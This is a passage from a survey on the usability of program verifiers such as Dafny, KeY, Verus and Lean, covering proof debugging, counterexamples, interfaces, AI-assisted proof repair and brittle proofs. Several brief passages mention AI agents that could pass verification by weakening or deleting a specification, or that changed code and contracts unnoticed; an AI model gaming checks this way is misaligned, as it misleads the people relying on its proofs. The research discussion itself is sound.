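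This happens because the verifier uses the solver to check whether any permitted input leads to a negative result. If the solver establishes that none does, the proof is complete. If it finds such an input or can't decide, the verifier reports an error. Even finding an input doesn't show whether the programmer should change the code or the contract, as with the purse that lacked `amount <= balance`. One practitioner interviewed by Brugger and colleagues said a common frustration was how hard it is to tell whether the tool, the solver or the software is at fault.

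### Probing with assertions and assumptions

In the discount example, an inexperienced user suspected `factor` and added an assertion that it lies between 0 and 1. Dafny proved the assertion, but the postcondition still failed. The missing piece was a fact about multiplication:

```dafny
assert 0.0 <= x && 0.0 <= factor ==> 0.0 <= x * factor;
```

With this line before the last assignment, Dafny proved both the assertion and the postcondition. To find the line, the user had to know that solvers have trouble with multiplication, which is unrelated to how discounts work.

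All 14 participants in the study by Mugnier and colleagues debugged proofs by adding assertions or loop invariants. Rather like a breakpoint, an assertion lets the user check what Dafny can establish at a particular line. One participant asserted the postcondition at every exit from a method to find the path that failed. Another added conditionals to split a proof into cases. In `applyDiscount`, a separate branch for `x == 0.0` would show whether Dafny can prove that case.

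Users also add temporary assumptions to find out what a proof lacks. If `assume 0.0 <= x * factor;` makes the error disappear, the proof lacked that statement, and the user now has to prove it. But the same line would also remove the error from the version without `requires 0.0 <= x`, where the statement can be false, so the user still has to judge whether it is true. If the `assume` stays in the file, the proof does not cover inputs that violate it.

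Finding out why a proof failed can take many annotations. One participant recalled needing 50 assertions at a single intermediate point. The two professors in the study thought the underlying difficulty was that users must keep track of the prover's state in their heads, including every fact available to it at each line. Proof assistants such as Isabelle, Rocq and Lean display those facts, and the KeY extension that shows open goals inside the Java source is another attempt to make them visible. Participants with a background in formal methods often wanted to find the root cause of a failure, while software engineers might prefer a suggested fix that let them carry on.

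Brugger and colleagues heard similar complaints about other tools. Nine of their 29 participants described automated verifiers as black boxes, and eight asked for more information about the tool's internal state. Some wanted a list of the facts known at a given point, and others wanted to see which "for all" statements the solver had used. A solver cannot try every value of *i* in a statement about all *i*, so it applies the statement only to values that appear in expressions matching a pattern, called a trigger. If no expression matches, the solver doesn't use a true and relevant fact, and the user sees only a failed proof. Eight participants named quantifiers and triggers as a fundamental difficulty. More than half of the participants had helped build tools they used, so inexperience can't explain these complaints.

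### Why counterexamples can mislead

When the solver finds that some values break the statement, it can also return them as a counterexample. For `applyDiscount` without its first precondition, it might return an `x` of −10 and a `percent` of 50. Most programmers would notice the negative input immediately. Ten of the 29 participants in the study by Brugger and colleagues described counterexamples as useful for debugging.

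Dafny can display counterexamples, but only one of the 14 users in the other study reported using them, with mixed results. That participant found that some counterexamples arise only because the verifier has too little information about the objects involved, and that recognising the genuine ones takes experience.

A solver that answers "unknown" may still return a counterexample it has not fully checked. For the correct version of `applyDiscount`, it could return a positive `x`, a positive `factor` and a negative product, because it did not evaluate the multiplication.

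With loops, a verifier can report a counterexample that the program never reaches. Suppose a loop raises `i` from 0 until it reaches 3, but the programmer has not written the invariant `i <= 3`. A verifier that relies only on the written invariants can prove that `i` is at least 3 after the loop, but not that it equals 3, so it may report `i = 4` as a counterexample. A user who looks for a bug in the code will find nothing, but the value is a good clue to the missing invariant if the user understands that it shows a gap in the proof.

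The translation into solver formulas adds further confusion. *ExVerus* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to extract a counterexample from Verus, an auto-active verifier for Rust, for a program that finds the largest number in an array. Verus turned the failed proof into a query of 7,083 lines, and the solver returned "unknown" with a log of 3,130 lines. The researchers searched the log by hand and found an array of length 1,681 with most of its entries unspecified. The relevant entry appeared under the internal name `Poly!val!31`. Because of such misleading values, the developers of Verus have decided to stop supporting counterexamples.

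### Students who rewrote correct programs

Runge, Thüm and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing Correctness-by-Construction with Post-Hoc Verification*, recorded what people do when they can't tell why verification failed. Ten students from a software quality course each solved one small task with KeY and another with CorC, with 30 minutes for each. In CorC, the programmer builds a program in small refinement steps, and the prover checks each one separately. The tasks were to find the index of an array's largest element and to compute a quotient and remainder without using division. The researchers supplied the preconditions and postconditions, so the students wrote only the code and the intermediate annotations, such as loop invariants. The researchers collected 347 snapshots, one each time a student ran the verifier.

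With KeY, eight of the ten final programs were correct, but the students had verified only two. No KeY proof succeeded on the first attempt, even when the program was correct, because the loop invariant was wrong or too weak. Many students changed the code in response. Some turned one correct program into another, up to ten times, without finding an invariant strong enough for KeY. One student started with a correct program for the largest element and repeatedly switched the direction of the loop, but never specified in the invariant which elements the loop had already visited.

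CorC links a failure to a particular statement, and most students thought it was the better tool for avoiding or fixing defects. However, they verified only three of the ten CorC programs. Four of the ten were correct and two were incomplete. One student had a correct program with a wrong loop invariant and introduced a bug while trying to verify it. The students were more familiar with Java than with CorC's editor, and ten people are too few to show which tool is better. But the snapshots do show that a student who knows where a proof fails still has to work out whether to change the code or the invariant there.

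### How experts debug

Experts use trial and error too, but the more successful ones plan it. In *What's in a Proof?*, Jain, Barke and colleagues (2025) recorded every edit and verifier run while eight people at Microsoft Research solved short tasks. Half worked in Verus and half in F\*, a functional language whose verifier also relies on an SMT solver. Six of the eight were designers or maintainers of the language they used.

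They debugged much as the Dafny users did, with `assume` and `assert`. In Verus they also commented out parts of the code and specification to work on one problem at a time. One expert described starting with the contract and adding `assume(false)`, which makes everything after it pass. The expert then added invariants and assertions and, when stuck, narrowed the assumptions until the cause became clear. The same expert still spent most of one task on a seemingly simple property of subranges, which Verus accepted immediately after a rewrite using "for all". Even an experienced F\* user complained of "opacity in what's missing and errors".

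The experts who ran the verifier most often completed fewer of their proofs. Jain and colleagues grouped the eight Verus sessions by working style. Three of the five sessions with the most frequent runs ended in a proof, compared with all three of the others. In the two failed sessions, the number of runs rose steeply towards the end, while another expert solved the same two tasks with at most half as many runs. People probably run the verifier more when they are stuck, so the frequent runs may not have caused the failures. Still, the pattern resembles that of the KeY students, who kept running the verifier without learning what to change.

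### Error messages as input for a model

A language model receives the same message as a person, whether a tool returns it automatically or a student pastes it into ChatGPT. According to *Schwarz* (2026), a model told only that verification failed cannot determine whether the specification is wrong, some context is missing, or the solver cannot handle the way a fact is written, so its repairs often become unfocused. *Schwarz* proposes showing the model the solver obligations that failed. *Goedel-Code-Prover* (2026) also describes SMT solvers as black boxes to the model, and uses Lean because it displays the open goals and the available facts.

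*Fewer Assumptions by Design* (Antoneac, Lucanu and Gavrilut, 2026) describes several misleading error messages encountered while using Claude and Codex to verify doubly linked lists in Verus. These lists pose the same problem as mutually dependent objects, since each element refers to both its neighbours. If the proof omits a record of an intermediate state, the error may appear several lines later with no obvious connection to the omission. If proof steps are in the wrong place, or a trigger is too specific for the solver to use, Verus reports only that the final postcondition failed.

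The researchers wrote instructions for the models, including a guide for classifying a failure as a weak specification, a mismatch or a bug, and a rule never to weaken the specification to hide a bug. With these instructions, two runs of Claude 4.8 on one list implementation left no unproved assumptions, while a run of Codex 5.2 left 46. The researchers did not run the same models without the guide, so it is unclear how much the guide helped.

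Even a vague error message normally includes a location. *Laurel* (2024) describes a tool that uses this location to generate missing assertions for Dafny. According to *Formalising Software Requirements using Large Language Models* (2025), Laurel analyses the error message to find where an assertion is missing and puts a placeholder there. It also shows the model example assertions from a codebase. It succeeded on 56.6% of a set of assertions taken from real projects. This approach suits the failure in `applyDiscount`, where the code and contract are correct and one fact is missing. If the precondition on `x` were missing instead, no assertion that Dafny could prove would help.

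AutoVerus, a system for Verus, gives the model handwritten repair advice for each type of error. *Can LLMs Reason Like Automated Theorem Provers for Rust Verification?* (2026) describes a repair agent that needs similar advice. The agent is instructed to parenthesize each type conversion, because several conversions together can produce misleading messages.

Such advice can go out of date. Yang and colleagues compared AutoVerus with a simple loop that returned Verus's error messages to the model with one general repair prompt. On 146 tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 75.3% with AutoVerus and 83.6% with the simple loop. DeepSeek-V3.1 solved 24.7% and 60.3%, respectively. AutoVerus was at a disadvantage because its developers had designed it for an older version of Verus, but users of a changing verifier will often have tools designed for an older version.

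One of AutoVerus's failures resembles those of the KeY students. A loop had the invariant `sum[0] <= i`, which might be false before the first pass because `sum[0]` could initially hold any value. Verus reported that the invariant did not hold before the loop. AutoVerus made 16 failed attempts to fix this error. ExVerus, built by Yang and colleagues, found a counterexample with `i = 0` and `sum[0] = 1`. It then changed the invariant to apply only when `i > 0`, and the proof succeeded.

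### Repair with and without counterexamples

If poor messages hold models back, better feedback should raise their success rate. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) tests this most directly, although on questions about requirements instead of program proofs. It kept the model, prompt and verifier the same and changed only the response to a wrong answer. Telling the model only that its answer was wrong barely raised final accuracy, from 55.4% without feedback to 58.5%. Listing the violated requirements raised it to 80.0%, and adding a counterexample from the solver raised it to 98.5%.

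For program proofs, ExVerus avoids the unreadable solver output by asking the model to write a small query about the program's own variables. The query may simplify the problem, for instance by fixing an array's length at two. The solver then supplies values for those variables. For errors involving loop invariants, ExVerus inserts these values into the loop and uses Verus to check that they cause the reported failure.

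ExVerus then uses a model to judge whether the program could reach that state. If it could, the invariant is false and needs replacing; otherwise it is too weak and needs strengthening. ExVerus generates several repairs and prioritizes those that rule out the most counterexamples.

Yang and colleagues compared a version that received only error messages, a version that also received unchecked counterexamples, and the full system. The obfuscated tasks are programs rewritten to look different but behave the same, which makes it harder for a model to rely on memory.

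| Model | Tasks | Error messages | With counterexamples | Full ExVerus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | VerusBench | 43.2% | 46.6% | 51.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | VerusBench | 60.3% | 64.4% | 71.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | VerusBench | 83.6% | 84.9% | 88.4% |
| GPT-4o | Obfuscated | 28.6% | 35.3% | 41.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Obfuscated | 61.3% | 65.4% | 81.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Obfuscated | 86.8% | 85.7% | 90.6% |

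Counterexamples alone improved results for GPT-4o and DeepSeek by about three to seven percentage points, but made little difference for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The full system did better in every comparison, but it also generates five candidate repairs in each round and keeps the best, so better diagnosis may explain only part of the gain.

In *Curriculum Proof Repair with Learned Counterexamples*, Sun, Yang and Pei (2026) trained a model to write counterexamples without a solver. In one example, a program looks for the largest profit from buying a share and later selling it. Its loop invariant wrongly required the best profit so far to cover all future days too. The model proposed the prices 5, 3 and 7. With these prices the invariant fails before the loop starts, because the best profit is 0 but buying at 5 and selling at 7 would earn 2. The repair limited the invariant to the days already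 processed.

To measure the effect, the researchers trained two copies of the same open model. One learned to reason in ordinary prose before repairing a proof, and the other to write down a concrete failing state first. The second copy had a higher success rate across 471 problems (50.5% versus 39.3%) but a lower one on 53 tasks from systems software (9.4% versus 15.1%).

The researchers also gave the diagnoses to other models, using 118 proofs that earlier attempts had failed to repair. Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired 37 of them with prose diagnoses and 46 with counterexamples from the fully trained model. The same change raised DeepSeek-V4's total from 14 to 23 and Qwen3-Coder's from 16 to 18. The counterexamples came from a model with more training than the one that wrote the prose, so the gains cannot be attributed entirely to the format.

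Sun and colleagues acknowledge that some of these counterexamples may be invalid, but a case from Yang and colleagues suggests why even those might help. A coding agent had to prove that a property of a Kubernetes controller, once true, stays true. It left a crucial step empty and concluded that the proof was impossible with the facts it had. A second run with the ordinary prompt also failed. When the prompt asked for a counterexample, the agent wrote out two specific states, listed the reasoning missing between them, and then completed the proof. The property was true, so no genuine counterexample existed. The request probably helped by making the agent specify what remained to be proved.

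The difficulty therefore carries over to AI-assisted tools, but it seems to matter less for stronger models. A general coding agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a simple prompt completed 81% of the tasks in a benchmark of verified systems software, without specially prepared counterexamples. That model is more than a year old, and its successors may depend less on such help. Better error messages also have limits. *MathAdv* (2026) found that Lean's error messages helped models with local mistakes such as syntax errors, but did not reliably repair a wrong proof strategy. KeY's error information also did little for GPT-4o in Teuber and Beckert's tests.

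These repair experiments also leave out much of the diagnosis that people have to do. Yang and colleagues and Sun and colleagues used programs that can be verified against their specifications, so only the helper annotations needed work. Sun and colleagues also rejected any repair that changed the code or the specification. A programmer whose proof of `applyDiscount` fails doesn't know whether the code can be verified against its specification. If `requires 0.0 <= x` is missing, a tool that may write only helper annotations will keep failing until it reaches its limit. If the tool may also edit the contract, it can get a proof by adding the precondition, but also by deleting the postcondition.

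## Following and steering a proof in progress

When a proof fails, KeY users can open it and see where it stopped, whereas Dafny users have to investigate the failure without seeing the proof. KeY users get much more information, but they have to find their way around a proof that the tool built mostly by itself. Since 2012, researchers have studied how KeY users cope with this. The findings matter again now that people hand proofs to AI tools and may have to take over when the tools get stuck.

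### What a KeY user sees

KeY stores a proof as a tree. The original proof obligation is at the root, and each rule application adds a node below it. A rule that distinguishes cases, such as the two outcomes of an `if`, splits the branch. A branch closes when KeY has proved its goal, and the proof is complete when every branch has closed. KeY has about 1,500 rules, according to Pfeifer and colleagues. It also has "macros", which do more than a single rule but less than the full automatic strategy. A macro applies only one kind of rule, such as those that execute Java code.

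If the strategy gets stuck, the user has to work out what the remaining goals mean. Suppose the contract of `transfer` lacks the precondition `other != this`. KeY describes memory with two functions. `store(h, o, f, v)` is the heap `h` after the program writes the value `v` to field `f` of object `o`, and `select(h, o, f)` reads a field. Write *b* for the sender's balance on entry, which is `select(heap, self, balance)`, and *a* for the amount. The two assignments in `transfer` then produce these heaps:

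```
h1 = store(heap, self, balance, b − a)
h2 = store(h1, other, balance, select(h1, other, balance) + a)
```

The postcondition becomes `select(h2, self, balance) = b − a`. To simplify the left side, KeY needs to know whether `other` and `self` are the same object, so it splits the proof. If they are different objects, the left side is *b* − *a* and the branch closes. If they are the same object, the transfer leaves the balance at *b*, as shown earlier, and the equation reduces to *a* = 0. In simplified form, the user is left with this goal:

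```
wellFormed(heap),  self.created = TRUE,
other = self,
amount >= 0,
select(heap, self, balance) >= amount
   ==>
amount = 0
```

Everything above the arrow is an assumption, and the formula below it remains to be proved. Nothing in the code or the contract requires the amount to be 0, so a user who starts with that formula will probably be puzzled. The clue is `other = self`, in the middle of the assumptions. The first line contains technical facts that KeY added automatically.

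Real goals are longer and harder to recognise. KeY rewrites formulas into standard forms that suit its automation, so `0 <= to` may become `to > -1`. It may also replace a large repeated term with a new constant that has no counterpart in the program. It keeps several copies of a local variable, with names like `k_0` and `k_1`, for different points in the execution. Each step is simple enough to check, but a long proof has too many steps to read.

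Many of these steps are unnecessary. *Advancements in User Interface and Usability of KeY* (Pfeifer, 2023) reports on a feature that removes unneeded steps from a finished proof. It could often remove very large parts of the proof, and the share it removed tended to grow with the proof's size. Most of the removed steps had rewritten formulas that the proof never used again. Someone who reads such a proof from the top will spend much of their time on steps the proof doesn't need.

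The user's idea of the proof is much shorter. For `transfer`, it might be that one balance goes down and the other goes up, as the contract specifies. Grebing calls the difference between this idea and the partly automatic proof a gap. The central hypothesis of her thesis is that this gap is one of the main problems in interactive verification.

### What users of KeY and Isabelle reported

In 2012, Beckert and Grebing sent KeY users a questionnaire based on "cognitive dimensions", a set of concepts for judging how a notation helps or hinders its users. One of these is whether the notation hides dependencies between its parts. Beckert, Grebing and Böhl (2014) explain in *How to Put Usability into Focus* that the aim was to get a first impression of users' opinions and develop hypotheses for later work.

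Their next study consisted of two focus groups, one with seven KeY users and one with five users of the proof assistant Isabelle. The KeY group had one novice, two intermediate users and four experts, and the Isabelle group had one novice, two intermediate users and two experts. The researchers recruited participants through personal contacts, and most were master's or doctoral students who had used the tool for their thesis.

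Participants named strengths and weaknesses of their tool, sketched how they usually go about a proof, and marked the steps they repeat. They also discussed what takes the most time and what they do when they get stuck. The moderators then showed screenshots of features that did not exist yet and asked participants to guess what each one did before judging it. One feature would trace a formula back to the original goal. Another, for KeY, would highlight what changed between two neighbouring nodes of the proof tree.

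Users often did not fully understand what the automatic strategies had done. A strategy could apply many rules without reporting them, leaving the user with a proof state different from the last one they had seen. Some users copied things into a separate text editor to make sense of the current state. They also complained about slow interfaces and unreliable loading of saved proofs. *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of research on verified software, summarizes these groups' preferences as intuitive proofs, comprehensible steps and a convenient interface.

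The two discussions involved twelve people recruited through personal contacts, too small and selective a group to show how common a problem is, and the moderators sometimes asked leading questions. But users of both tools described losing track of the proof, although Isabelle users write proofs as text and KeY users mostly click on formulas. This suggests that the automation causes the problem more than either style of interface does. Preparing, running and analysing the two discussions took about 180 to 280 hours of work, which may help explain why there are so few studies like this.

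### A model of the gap and a test with nine users

Beckert and Grebing (2015), in *Interactive Theorem Proving*, tried to describe more exactly where the gap arises. They model the user and the prover as two systems that take turns. Let *u* be the user's state of mind, which includes a plan for the proof and a simplified picture of where the prover has got to. Let *p* be the prover's actual state, which includes the proof tree. One round goes like this:

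1. The user inspects *p* and updates *u*.
2. The user decides, on the basis of *u*, whether to look further, stop, or do something to the proof.
3. If the user does something to the proof, the prover receives the command. The user also updates *u* to match what they expect to happen.
4. The prover applies rules, changing *p* each time, until its strategy can go no further.

In the fourth step, *p* may change ten thousand times while *u* stays the same. The user notices the difference in the next round, when they have to connect the new goal with their plan. In the `transfer` example, the user expects a closed proof and finds a goal about an amount of 0. Users who alternate between inspecting and deciding without changing the proof are probably trying to make that connection.

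According to the model, a gap can open because the strategy went too far, or because the user's plan was wrong or too coarse. Going back to an earlier node helps in the first case, but in the second the user has to correct or refine the plan, and going back only delays that. The model does not cover how people form a plan, and it assumes that the user waits while the prover works.

To see whether real proofs look like this, Beckert and Grebing observed nine intermediate and expert KeY users. They left out novices because they expected experienced users to have larger proofs and therefore more trouble with the gap. The participants thought aloud while the researchers recorded their screens. In the first task, participants had 10 to 15 minutes to verify a Java method that removes the *k*-th element of an array. Its contract was deliberately incomplete, and they could change the contract or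 the code.

The later tasks tested a prototype of the tracing feature from the focus groups. Participants looked at partial proofs, one about a Java method and one in pure logic with meaningless names. They had to explain the situation, say where two formulas had come from and name the next step, both with and without the feature.

In their 2015 paper, Beckert and Grebing reported only on the first part of the session. Almost everyone used or mentioned an option that hides intermediate steps, which makes the proof tree small enough to survey. Some users ran the automatic strategy again before looking at anything, in case it needed more steps. Others said that if the strategy "went too far", they would cut the tree back to a point they understood, such as the end of the symbolic execution, and continue with rules they chose individually. They would lose some of the prover's work but would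 have a proof state they could follow.

*Seamless Interactive Program Verification* (Grebing, Klamroth and Ulbrich, 2019) reports further observations from the same research. Participants often switched between the proof and the annotated program to find out which formula belonged to which line. To do this, one placed a text editor with the program next to the KeY window. Participants also criticised how KeY renames things. Some started KeY early and used its feedback to improve the specification step by step, while others spent a long time on the specification first.

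These observations fit the model but do not measure the gap. A study could measure it by timing how long users take to explain a goal after ten rule applications and after ten thousand.

### Interfaces that stay closer to the program

If users keep going back to the source code to understand the proof, the tool could show them the proof in terms of the code. Hentschel's *Integrating Symbolic Execution, Debugging and Verification* (2016) presents one such tool, the Symbolic Execution Debugger, which uses KeY's prover but looks like a debugger. Its tree shows the paths the program can take, with a statement at each node, instead of logical rules and formulas.

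In a controlled experiment in 2016, Hentschel, Hähnle and Bubel had users alternate between KeY's usual window and the debugger while answering questions about proof attempts. The KeY project reports that the debugger was more effective for understanding the attempts. This is stronger evidence than the focus groups provide, because the same people tried both interfaces. However, the result concerns understanding, and someone who understands a goal may still be unable to finish the proof.

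Grebing, Klamroth and Ulbrich wanted users to be able to move between levels of detail without losing their place. Their prototype, DIVE, works on Dafny programs and has four views: an overview of what is proved and what is open, the source code, the logical formulas of one goal, and the commands that make up its proof. Only neighbouring views appear together, so the user moves from the program to the logic one step at a time. Selecting a goal highlights the corresponding path through the code, and the user can ask where a formula came from.

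In the DIVE example, a method walks through a linked list to find the element at a given position. The solver cannot prove that a loop invariant still holds after each pass. In ordinary Dafny, the user would have to guess a helpful assertion. In DIVE, the user opens the goal and finds a "for all" assumption that the solver has not applied to the right value. The user clicks on it, supplies the value, and lets the solver finish. The user could instead find a contradiction in the same view and trace its formulas back to a mistake in the code.

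DIVE also records each click as a text command, so users can mix clicking and typing. A 1998 study by Aitken and colleagues, mentioned in *QED at Large*, gives some support for offering text. Its results fitted the view that people treat proving more as a kind of programming than as pointing at formulas or editing a structure. Grebing and colleagues had not yet tested DIVE with users, but they proposed an experiment in which some groups would have only one style of interaction and others would have both.

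The KeY extension by Pfeifer and colleagues, which shows open goals inside the Java source, takes the idea further. Applied to the faulty `transfer`, their approach would give something like this:

```java
void transfer(Purse other, int amount) {
    //@ assume 0 <= amount && amount <= balance;
    balance = balance - amount;
    other.balance = other.balance + amount;
    //@ assume other == this;
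    //@ assert balance == \old(balance) - amount;
}
```

The tool inserts the `assume` and `assert` lines only to display the goal, and it hides facts such as `wellFormed(heap)`. The assertion is the programmer's own postcondition, which is much easier to interpret than `amount = 0`, and its position shows when it has to hold.

To produce this view, the tool tracks where each part of a formula came from while KeY rewrites it. When a rule combines two formulas, the result has two origins. In early experiments, a small term could end up with nearly the whole contract as its origin, so the researchers now limit how origins accumulate. If a formula has a single origin, the tool shows the user's original text. Otherwise it tries to translate the formula back into JML.

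Six experts in formal verification, most of them experienced KeY users, tried the prototype. They worked on two variants of a program that encrypts text by shifting letters, with about 40 lines of Java and 50 lines of specification. Each variant had a small flaw in the code or the specification. Participants looked for the first flaw using only the new view, which had not been explained to them, and for the second using only KeY's usual list of formulas. They timed themselves.

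| Participant | New source view (minutes) | Usual view (minutes) | Minutes saved with the new view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.0 | 12.0 | 11.0 |
| 1 | 5.0 | 11.0 | 6.0 |
| 6 | 12.5 | 18.5 | 6.0 |
| 3 | 8.0 | 5.0 | −3.0 |
| 2 | 16.5 | 11.5 | −5.0 |
| 5 | 16.0 | 8.0 | −8.0 |
| Average | 9.8 | 11.0 | 1.2 |

All six participants found both flaws, and three were faster with the new view. The small difference between the averages depends on participant 4, who needed one minute for the first task. Without participant 4, the averages are 11.6 minutes for the new view and 10.8 for the usual one. The task order favoured the usual view, because participants had already seen almost the same program by the time they used it. They were also already familiar with that view. Jain and colleagues noticed how much familiarity matters when their F\* and Verus experts found it hard to work without their own tool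 setup.

The study by Pfeifer and colleagues shows that experts could understand the new view immediately. All of them correctly explained what the inserted lines meant, and they particularly liked not seeing KeY's technical details. Pfeifer and colleagues say that the measured times support no statistical conclusion and that the study does not show whether novices would benefit.

The prototype cannot yet display goals about frame conditions, which is an important limitation for object-oriented programs. The formula for "nothing else has changed" ranges over all fields, and JML has no way to express that. Frame conditions were among the things that stopped AutoProof's developers from verifying parts of the Monopoly game. Users who get stuck on such a goal have to return to the logical formulas. The same applies to goals that depend on whether an object has been created yet, which JML takes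 for granted.

### What control people want from an AI

KeY's automatic strategy follows fixed rules and never changes the program. A language model can do more. In 1996, Merriam and Harrison divided the work of proving into planning the proof, reusing earlier results, reflecting on progress so far, and articulating the steps to the tool. A model can take part in all four, so users have to decide which parts to do themselves.

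The best evidence on following and steering a proof in progress comes from mathematicians who use Lean. For *Human agency in initial human-AI proof formalization workflows*, Collins, Frieder and colleagues (2026) surveyed 31 people about formalization, which means translating an ordinary mathematical statement and its proof into a language that a computer can check. They ran the survey in October and November 2025 and recruited people through university mailing lists, professors who teach Lean and the social network X. Of the 27 who gave a usable answer about future work, 18 wanted to keep high-level creative or strategic control, and four never wanted to use AI. About 70% wanted AI to automate core parts of formalization, but about 41% mentioned using it to discover proofs.

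The most common frustration was unreliability, which 73% of those who used AI sometimes or always complained about. Some of the wish for control may therefore have been a reaction to frequent mistakes, and better tools could weaken it. Other reasons had little to do with mistakes. Several people cared about the style of their proofs, and one respondent in the accompanying experiment disliked having a tool write too much code because "it makes me lose my mental model of how the program functions".

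That comment describes nearly the same gap as the one in KeY. The same person would happily accept a complete proof from an AI if it was short and compiled quickly, because their mental model then stayed intact. Users don't need to know each step of a finished proof, but not knowing the steps becomes a problem when they have to repair or continue it.

Collins and colleagues ran the experiment before the survey, between May and August 2025. Seven people, three beginners and four advanced or expert Lean users, each formalized six problems over two weeks. They received an ordinary written proof for each problem. One week they had only an editor and Lean, and the other week they could also use any AI tool. The researchers assigned the order at random. A result counted as correct only if both the statement and the proof were right.

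Access to tools raised the probability of a correct result by 30 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 10 to 50 points. People took about seven minutes longer on average with tools, but this difference was not significant. The interval runs from 44 minutes faster to 57 minutes slower, so a large effect in either direction remains possible. Nobody solved the geometry problem, with or without AI.

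The comparison may exaggerate the benefit over ordinary work, because the week without tools was unusually strict. In *QED in Context* (2025), Shi, Torczon and colleagues observed 30 users of the proof assistants Rocq and Lean. According to Jain and colleagues, these users relied heavily on external resources and worked in short feedback loops with the proof assistant. One participant in the Lean experiment mainly missed a search engine for existing theorems. The theorem for the analysis problem was already in Lean's mathematical library, so a good search could help a lot.

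In the screen recordings the researchers examined, five participants kept control by doing most of the formalization themselves and using AI for autocompletion or for finding lemmas. They often rejected its suggestions. In Merriam and Harrison's terms, they handed some reuse and articulation to the AI and kept the planning themselves.

One of the least experienced participants, who knew little Lean or mathematics, let the AI do nearly everything. They pasted a problem into two chatbots and spent about an hour copying the answers into Lean and the error messages back. Later they prompted GitHub Copilot eight times within five minutes, with requests like "finish this", and accepted seven of the results outright. They solved the problem, but took about three times as long as the average participant and left a comment in the file apologising for how ugly it was. It was the only problem they solved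 with AI. Since inexperience could also explain these difficulties, the result does not show that delegating so much caused them.

Another participant used nine tools during the study. On the same problem, they generated a statement with one tool, asked a second for proof steps, accepted a large block from a third and had a fourth rewrite part of it. They then deleted almost everything and wrote a much simpler proof mostly by hand, though the AI output may still have helped them find it. KeY users who cut the proof tree back to a point they understood made a similar choice.

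Participants also described the control they wanted. One wanted to outline a proof, such as induction with certain lemmas, and have the tool fill in the rest. Another wanted to leave a lemma unproved and keep working on the main theorem while an AI tried to prove it in the background. A third wanted continuous feedback based on Lean's open goals instead of attempts to write the whole proof at once. In all three cases, the person sets the intermediate goals, so the AI can do any amount of work between two of them without making the rest of the proof harder to follow.

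Both parts of the study predate the wide use of coding agents, and the complaints about reliability concern models from 2025. Coding agents can run the proof assistant, read its errors and search its library themselves. This removes much of the tedious switching between tools, but agents also take more steps before the person looks at the result. No study seems to have observed people directing such agents through a proof yet.

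*LeanSide* (2026), from a neighbouring area, describes a system that lets students write proofs in ordinary language and checks them through Lean. The researchers ran 27 two-hour sessions, 25 of which were usable. None of the participants knew enough Lean to write even a simple proof in it, and some had never opened the panel containing the Lean code before the session. Before submitting a proof, students explained their reasoning and rated their confidence in it. Because the students wrote the proofs themselves, the sessions can't show how people would steer an agent.

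### From mathematics to programs

Some of these findings should also apply to program verification. The participants used a proof assistant that reports errors and open goals, and their trouble with generated text they had not followed doesn't depend on the subject. Formalizing a statement is also similar to writing a specification, since Lean can check the proof but not whether the statement means what the author intended.

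Collins and colleagues gave their participants a correct proof to work from, so the participants started with a plan, but someone verifying `transfer` has to find the argument and may discover that there is none because the code is wrong. Proofs about programs also tend to have many similar goals, one for each path through the code, and large formulas generated by a tool. Few people would want to write these by hand or care how elegant they are. Mathematicians often read a proof to understand why a theorem is true, but a programmer may be content to know that the proof exists, provided the contract is right.

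Programmers may therefore want less control over the proof than mathematicians do, and more over the specification. This is a guess, because the survey asked only about mathematics, and the practitioners who mentioned AI to Brugger and colleagues hoped it would write both specifications and proofs.

The gap between the user's proof and the tool's proof will probably cause the most trouble when an agent stops before finishing. A person taking over the Codex run that left 46 assumptions unproved in Verus would have to find out which of them are true, which the rest of the proof needs, and what the agent was trying to do with them. KeY users in the same position at least know that their code and contract did not change while the strategy ran. Unless the tool forbids it, an agent may have changed both, along with the loop invariants. The person would then have to compare the program and its contract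 with the earlier version before they could learn much from the open goals.

Pfeifer and colleagues suggest giving their annotated source view to language models as well as to people, because it lists what is known and what remains to be proved at each point. A model and a person could then work from the same description of an unfinished proof. Nobody has tested this yet, and the view would have to cover frame conditions before it could help with most methods that change shared objects.

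## Keeping proofs working when the code or the prover changes

If someone changes what the code does, a finished proof may no longer apply. A proof can also fail because someone renamed a variable or installed a new version of the solver. Proofs that fail after such small or unrelated changes are called brittle. One of the Dafny users interviewed by Mugnier and colleagues described having to redo finished proofs as "soul crushing". If a language model can redo them for a few cents, brittleness might stop mattering to people.

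### How a harmless change breaks a proof

Each time an SMT solver applies a "for all" statement to a value that matches its trigger, it can produce new values to which the statement applies again. Without a limit, this could go on forever. Cebeci, Bjørner and colleagues (2026), in *A Deeper Look at Depth*, show how the limit itself can make a proof brittle. Their example, simplified here, also works for a purse that only accepts deposits. Write *b*(*i*) for the balance after *i* deposits. The solver knows that *b*(0) > 0, has to prove that *b*(3) > 0, and can use two general statements:

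```
A:   for all i,  b(i+1) > b(i)      cost 1
B:   for all i,  b(i+2) > b(i)      cost 3
```

The costs discourage the solver from using statements that tend to produce many new values. Each new value gets a depth, which is the depth of the value it came from plus the cost of the statement. Suppose the solver refuses any step deeper than 3. The result then depends on which statement it tries first:

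```
A first:  b(1) at depth 1,  b(2) at depth 2,  b(3) > b(2) at depth 3   →  proved
B first:  b(2) at depth 3,                    b(3) > b(2) at depth 4   →  unknown
```

In the second case, the solver reaches *b*(2) in one step that adds a lot of depth. It keeps the first depth it records, so it reaches the depth limit before the last step, even though nothing about the purse has changed. The order in which the solver tries statements can depend on variable names, the order of definitions in the file, or the random seed.

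A solver can also fail by applying so many statements that it runs out of time. *Cazamariposas*, by Zhou, Shah and colleagues, compared the two kinds of failure on unstable queries from Dafny and F\* projects, where a query is the formula that a verifier sends to the solver. The solver typically applied statements about 4,600 times before quickly answering "unknown", and about 270,000 times before timing out. Adding a true fact can therefore fix one proof but make the solver time out on another.

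### Why objects and large contexts make it worse

Frame conditions add many general statements to the solver's input. For example, the frame condition for `p.transfer(q, 3)` is that every object other than `p` and `q` keeps its field values. To prove that `savings` still contains 50 after ten transfers, the solver has to apply ten of these statements in turn. If the program mentions 20 purses and the solver applies every statement to every purse, it considers 200 cases, and the proof uses only ten of them.

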